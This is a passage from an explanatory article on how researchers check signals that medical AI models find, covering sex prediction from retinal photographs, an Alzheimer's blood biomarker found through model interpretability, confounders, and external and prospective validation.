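When a model finds an unfamiliar sign of disease, doctors have to check it in new patients, preferably at other hospitals, because nobody can prove it the way mathematicians proved the knot theorem. The best-documented case concerns the patient's sex, a fact with no diagnostic value.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists look at these photographs throughout their careers but cannot tell men's eyes from women's.

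In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts related to heart disease. On two other groups of patients, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that, given a random man and woman, they would tell which was which 97% of the time. In the larger of these groups, they estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age.

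In a 2020 letter about *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Another team's network has since reached 0.93, so the photographs clearly contain information about sex.

To locate the signal, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each predicted fact, without knowing which fact was being predicted. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%.

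A map like this shows a doctor where to look but not which feature to look for. The disc might be larger, brighter or differently shaped in men. Half the maps for sex highlighted nothing specific. The maps also came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the main ones and may have relied on different cues.

### Fourteen guesses about the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such pictures only as a source of ideas to test. They trained a network on 70% of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on unseen images from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on images from a public collection. Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97, but it had over 500 times as many training images.

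The team then made heat maps and used feature visualisation, which alters a photograph step by step to raise the network's predicted probability that it came from a man, or from a woman. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. The team drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in males".

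They measured all 14 quantities on 100 new photographs and retested nine of them on another 400. The table gives each effect size, which is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measurement | Effect in 100 images | Effect in 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
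| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Size of the vessel-free zone in the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

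The retest was clearly necessary, since four of the nine differences disappeared and the other five shrank. Some shrinkage is normal, because chance has exaggerated most of the differences that are large enough to detect in a small sample. But the fall from 1.07 to 0.27 for branches is hard to explain by chance alone, so the two sets of images may have differed in some other way.

The paper is also inconsistent about which nine hypotheses passed the first round. The text lists vessel coverage in the macula, the central part of the retina, but the retest replaces it with vessel coverage across the whole image. According to the published p-values, both passed, so the total should be ten.

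The five confirmed differences are less secure than they look. The p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because the team had stated the directions in advance, but two-sided tests would confirm only the differences in branches, nodes and brightness. Some patients also seem to have contributed more than one photograph, and the tests treat every photograph as independent. The first three rows of the table also measure nearly the same thing. A cautious reading is that men's retinas show slightly more branching vessels and a slightly darker area around the disc.

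Delavari and colleagues do not show that the network relies on these differences. They could have brightened the area around the disc in a man's photograph and checked whether the network's predicted probability that he was a man fell, but they report no such test. The confirmed differences are therefore facts about eyes that the network helped to find, much as the natural slope is a fact about knots. The headline of Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) overstates the result.

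### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to see the difference. In the test, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Everyone then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took the test again.

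| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

This is stronger evidence of transfer than the study with four grandmasters, because it had 57 participants, every question had a factual answer, and both groups started at chance. Experience with retinal images gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an older study of sorting chicks by sex, in which beginners did as well as professionals once someone had pointed out the right feature.

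It is less clear what the participants learned. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who could count the vessel nodes perfectly would pick the man from a pair about 58% of the time. Using all five confirmed features would raise this to about 65% if they were unrelated, but they overlap enough that the figure is probably nearer 60%. Yet the participants reached 66% by eye. Either the test pairs differed more than the 400 photographs did, or people picked up other cues while practising with feedback. A control group that practised without the presentation would show how much the stated features contributed.

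AUC measures how often the network would pick correctly from such a pair, so the participants' 66% can be compared directly with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. People and the network could be right about different pairs, so equal scores don't show that people learned everything the network had learned, though Delavari and colleagues consider the result consistent with that. The networks trained by Poplin and colleagues would get 97% of such pairs right, so people have not yet been taught most of what a network can detect in these photographs.

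The features weren't entirely new either. Poplin's result had already inspired Yamashita and colleagues, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, to compare men's and women's photographs using measurements that ophthalmologists had defined. A weighted combination of these, including colour near the optic disc and the angle of an artery, identified sex with 77.9% accuracy. Delavari and colleagues fairly object that the earlier team tried about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. Still, Yamashita's team found this combination without looking inside a network; knowing that a network could identify sex from the photographs was enough to make the search worthwhile.

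Other automatic searches of retinal images have mostly found features clinicians already knew. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues review methods that flag unusual patterns without being given labels in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*. They find that these methods identify established markers, especially those with strong contrast and clear outlines.

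In a follow-up on diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the sex of patients with the disease, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The team hypothesizes that women may have a higher risk of swelling in the macula, but acknowledges that the maps don't identify which features or lesions the networks use. The study stopped at the heat maps, so this hypothesis has not yet gone through the two rounds of measurement that eliminated most of the earlier guesses.

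### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The most prominent recent claim is in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which Goodfire wrote with the neuroscience company Prima Mente and released in January 2026. The paper reported that looking inside a DNA model had pointed to a new way of detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood. Goodfire sells interpretability, and its website presents Prima Mente as a customer, so both companies benefit if people believe the result.

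Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. In a living cell, DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, which partly protect it from being cut. Many fragments are therefore about 167 base pairs long, the length that goes around one spool plus a short linker. DNA also carries chemical tags called methyl groups that help control gene activity. Researchers had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in these tags, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically studied fragment length in the disease.

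Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and was trained on human DNA with its methyl groups marked. The company trained a classifier on the model's activations for blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's.

Goodfire then found that linear probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades. To find out what mattered for the diagnosis, the team trained an SAE and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the team had expected methylation to matter most.

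This is reasonable evidence that the classifier uses fragment length, but a more direct test would be to erase the nine features and check whether the diagnoses change. Researchers could interpret these SAE features because they already had the right quantity to compare them with, which they lack for most of the unnamed features in protein models.

The team then built a classifier that was much easier to interpret. They calculated seven simple statistics, such as the median fragment length, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the 81 people, and combined them in a weighted sum. Several of the 11 measure the share of fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA wound around a nucleosome. The table shows how this classifier and others did on 25 people from a different cohort,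 OPTIMA.

| Measurements used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than previously reported markers. Its estimated performance is higher, but the intervals overlap widely. The study analysed over 30 billion DNA fragments, but this test included only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't, the AUC would be based on 156 pairs, and one badly misranked patient could lower it by 0.08.

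The team also tried the combined classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (0.51). They interpret this as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that failed on samples from any new source would give the same result. Testing it on Alzheimer's patients whose blood was collected and processed alongside the Parkinson's samples would distinguish the two explanations.

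A separate study, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, found that among 1,446 people, the sizes of DNA fragments in blood changed with age, and other fragment characteristics differed in vascular, neurological and inflammatory diseases. This makes a link with Alzheimer's more plausible, but it also means that fragment patterns could differ because the patients were older or had more vascular disease than the controls. Goodfire matched patients and controls in the training group for age and sex, which helps, but not for everything else that affects blood.

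Cancer researchers already use fragment length, so someone could also have tested it without examining the model's internals. Goodfire claims only that interpretability helped to choose which of many possible signals to test first. That seems right, and the choice was not obvious, because the team had expected something else.

According to the technical account, fragment length may track the disease or may only correlate with confounders, and validation in larger cohorts is under way. Descriptions for other audiences omit most of these caveats. On its customer page, Goodfire credits its platform with "identifying a novel class of biomarkers", and the trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades had demonstrated that fragment patterns can act as a biomarker. A larger test by a group with no stake in either company would be much more informative than either statement.

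### Real in the data and useless in the clinic

A confounder is something that is correlated with the disease in the data but isn't part of the disease. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans. Hospital A specialises in the disease, so 800 of its scans come from patients who have it, compared with 200 of hospital B's. The hospitals use different scanners, which leave slightly different patterns in the image. A network that recognises only the scanner can label every scan from A diseased and every scan from B healthy, and be right 80% of the time.

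Testing the network on new scans from the same hospitals won't reveal the problem, because it will again score 80%. The signal is real and reproducible, but it is useless to a doctor at hospital A, where the network gives every patient the same answer. At a third hospital with a single scanner, the network can't do better than guessing.

Interpretability helps if it shows that the network relies on a label in the corner of the image, but it helps less when the confounder affects something that looks medically sensible. For example, if nurses leave patients' blood standing for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, white blood cells in the patients' tubes break down and release long pieces of DNA. Fragment length would then separate the groups, and an SAE would correctly show that the model uses it. Only someone who knew how the tubes had been handled would suspect that the difference came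 from handling rather than disease.

Some confounders are invisible to people. *Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence Able to Infer Race From Retinal Images* (Iapoce, 2023) describes a network that could infer infants' self-reported race from maps of their retinal vessels, which human graders can't do. If a disease is more common in one racial group in a dataset, perhaps because of where the hospital is, a network could use race as a shortcut to predict the disease while its heat maps highlighted the vessels. The same problem could affect the sex differences that Delavari and colleagues found. Their records didn't include ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether it differed between the men and women in their sample. In the diabetic study, though, they matched men and women for ethnicity, age, blood sugar and severity of disease.

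Small samples add to the risk. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that machine learning can find an answer that holds in one group of patients but not in the wider population. With 2,478 candidate measurements and 81 people, some measurements will separate the groups by chance. Resampling the same 81 people doesn't fully protect against this, because a chance pattern in the original sample tends to recur in the resamples.

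### Which checks separate the two

The easiest check needs no new data. In the example with two scanners, the researchers could calculate the AUC separately for each hospital. It would be 0.5 in both, because the network can't distinguish patients who share a scanner. Matching patients and controls, as in the diabetic study, works similarly, but only for recorded factors. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven multiple sclerosis diagnosis using genomic and medical imaging data* recommends matching and other causal inference methods because prediction alone can produce unreliable markers.

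Outside validation tests a finished model on patients from places that contributed nothing to its development. The 400 retinal photographs don't meet this standard, because they came from the same Vancouver hospital as about a third of the images used to develop the network. The 25 people in the Alzheimer's test are closer to meeting it, but they came from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, which is based in the same city as the training group. Even a new cohort removes only the confounders it doesn't share with the old one. If both studies had handled patients' blood differently from volunteers' blood, the resulting false signal would still pass validation.

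A model's accuracy can vary a lot across outside datasets. HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (2026) describes a Japanese model that estimates age from a fundus photograph and a blood sugar measurement. Its average error was 2.8 years in internal validation, 3.4 years in an outside cohort of 135 eyes and 8.6 years in another of 4,992 eyes. For comparison, always guessing the average age gave an error of 7 to 8.5 years in the data used by Poplin and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the ages in the large Japanese test may have been more spread out. Still, the smaller outside cohort alone would give much too favourable an impression of the model.

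The best way to test a diagnostic marker is with a prospective study. Researchers fix the formula in advance, recruit people before anyone knows their diagnosis, handle every sample the same way, and compare the predictions with later diagnoses. The handling of a sample then can't depend on the diagnosis, and the study includes the uncertain cases that doctors need help with, which a comparison of confirmed patients with healthy volunteers would leave out.

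A plausible biological explanation can't replace such a study. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives arguments for and against the idea that explanations lead to medical discoveries. One argument in favor is that they can reveal correlations of which a human observer is "totally ignorant". As a counterargument, the paper cites radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because of a theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

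Even a signal that passes every check can be useless if doctors already have the information. Poplin and colleagues also predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone. The standard European risk calculator, SCORE, achieved 0.72, and adding the network's prediction did not improve it. The study had only 105 events, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the photograph seems mostly to reveal information such as age and blood pressure, which a clinic can get more easily. It could still help when some of a patient's measurements are missing.

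A test based on fragment length would also have competitors. NIH's *New Alzheimer’s blood test may tell when symptoms are around the corner* (2026) reports that current blood tests already diagnose Alzheimer's reliably by detecting signs of amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease. It also describes another candidate signal, circular RNA molecules. People with high levels of them had nearly three times the risk of developing symptoms. A fragment test would be worth using only if it gave doctors information that these tests miss, or did the same job more cheaply.
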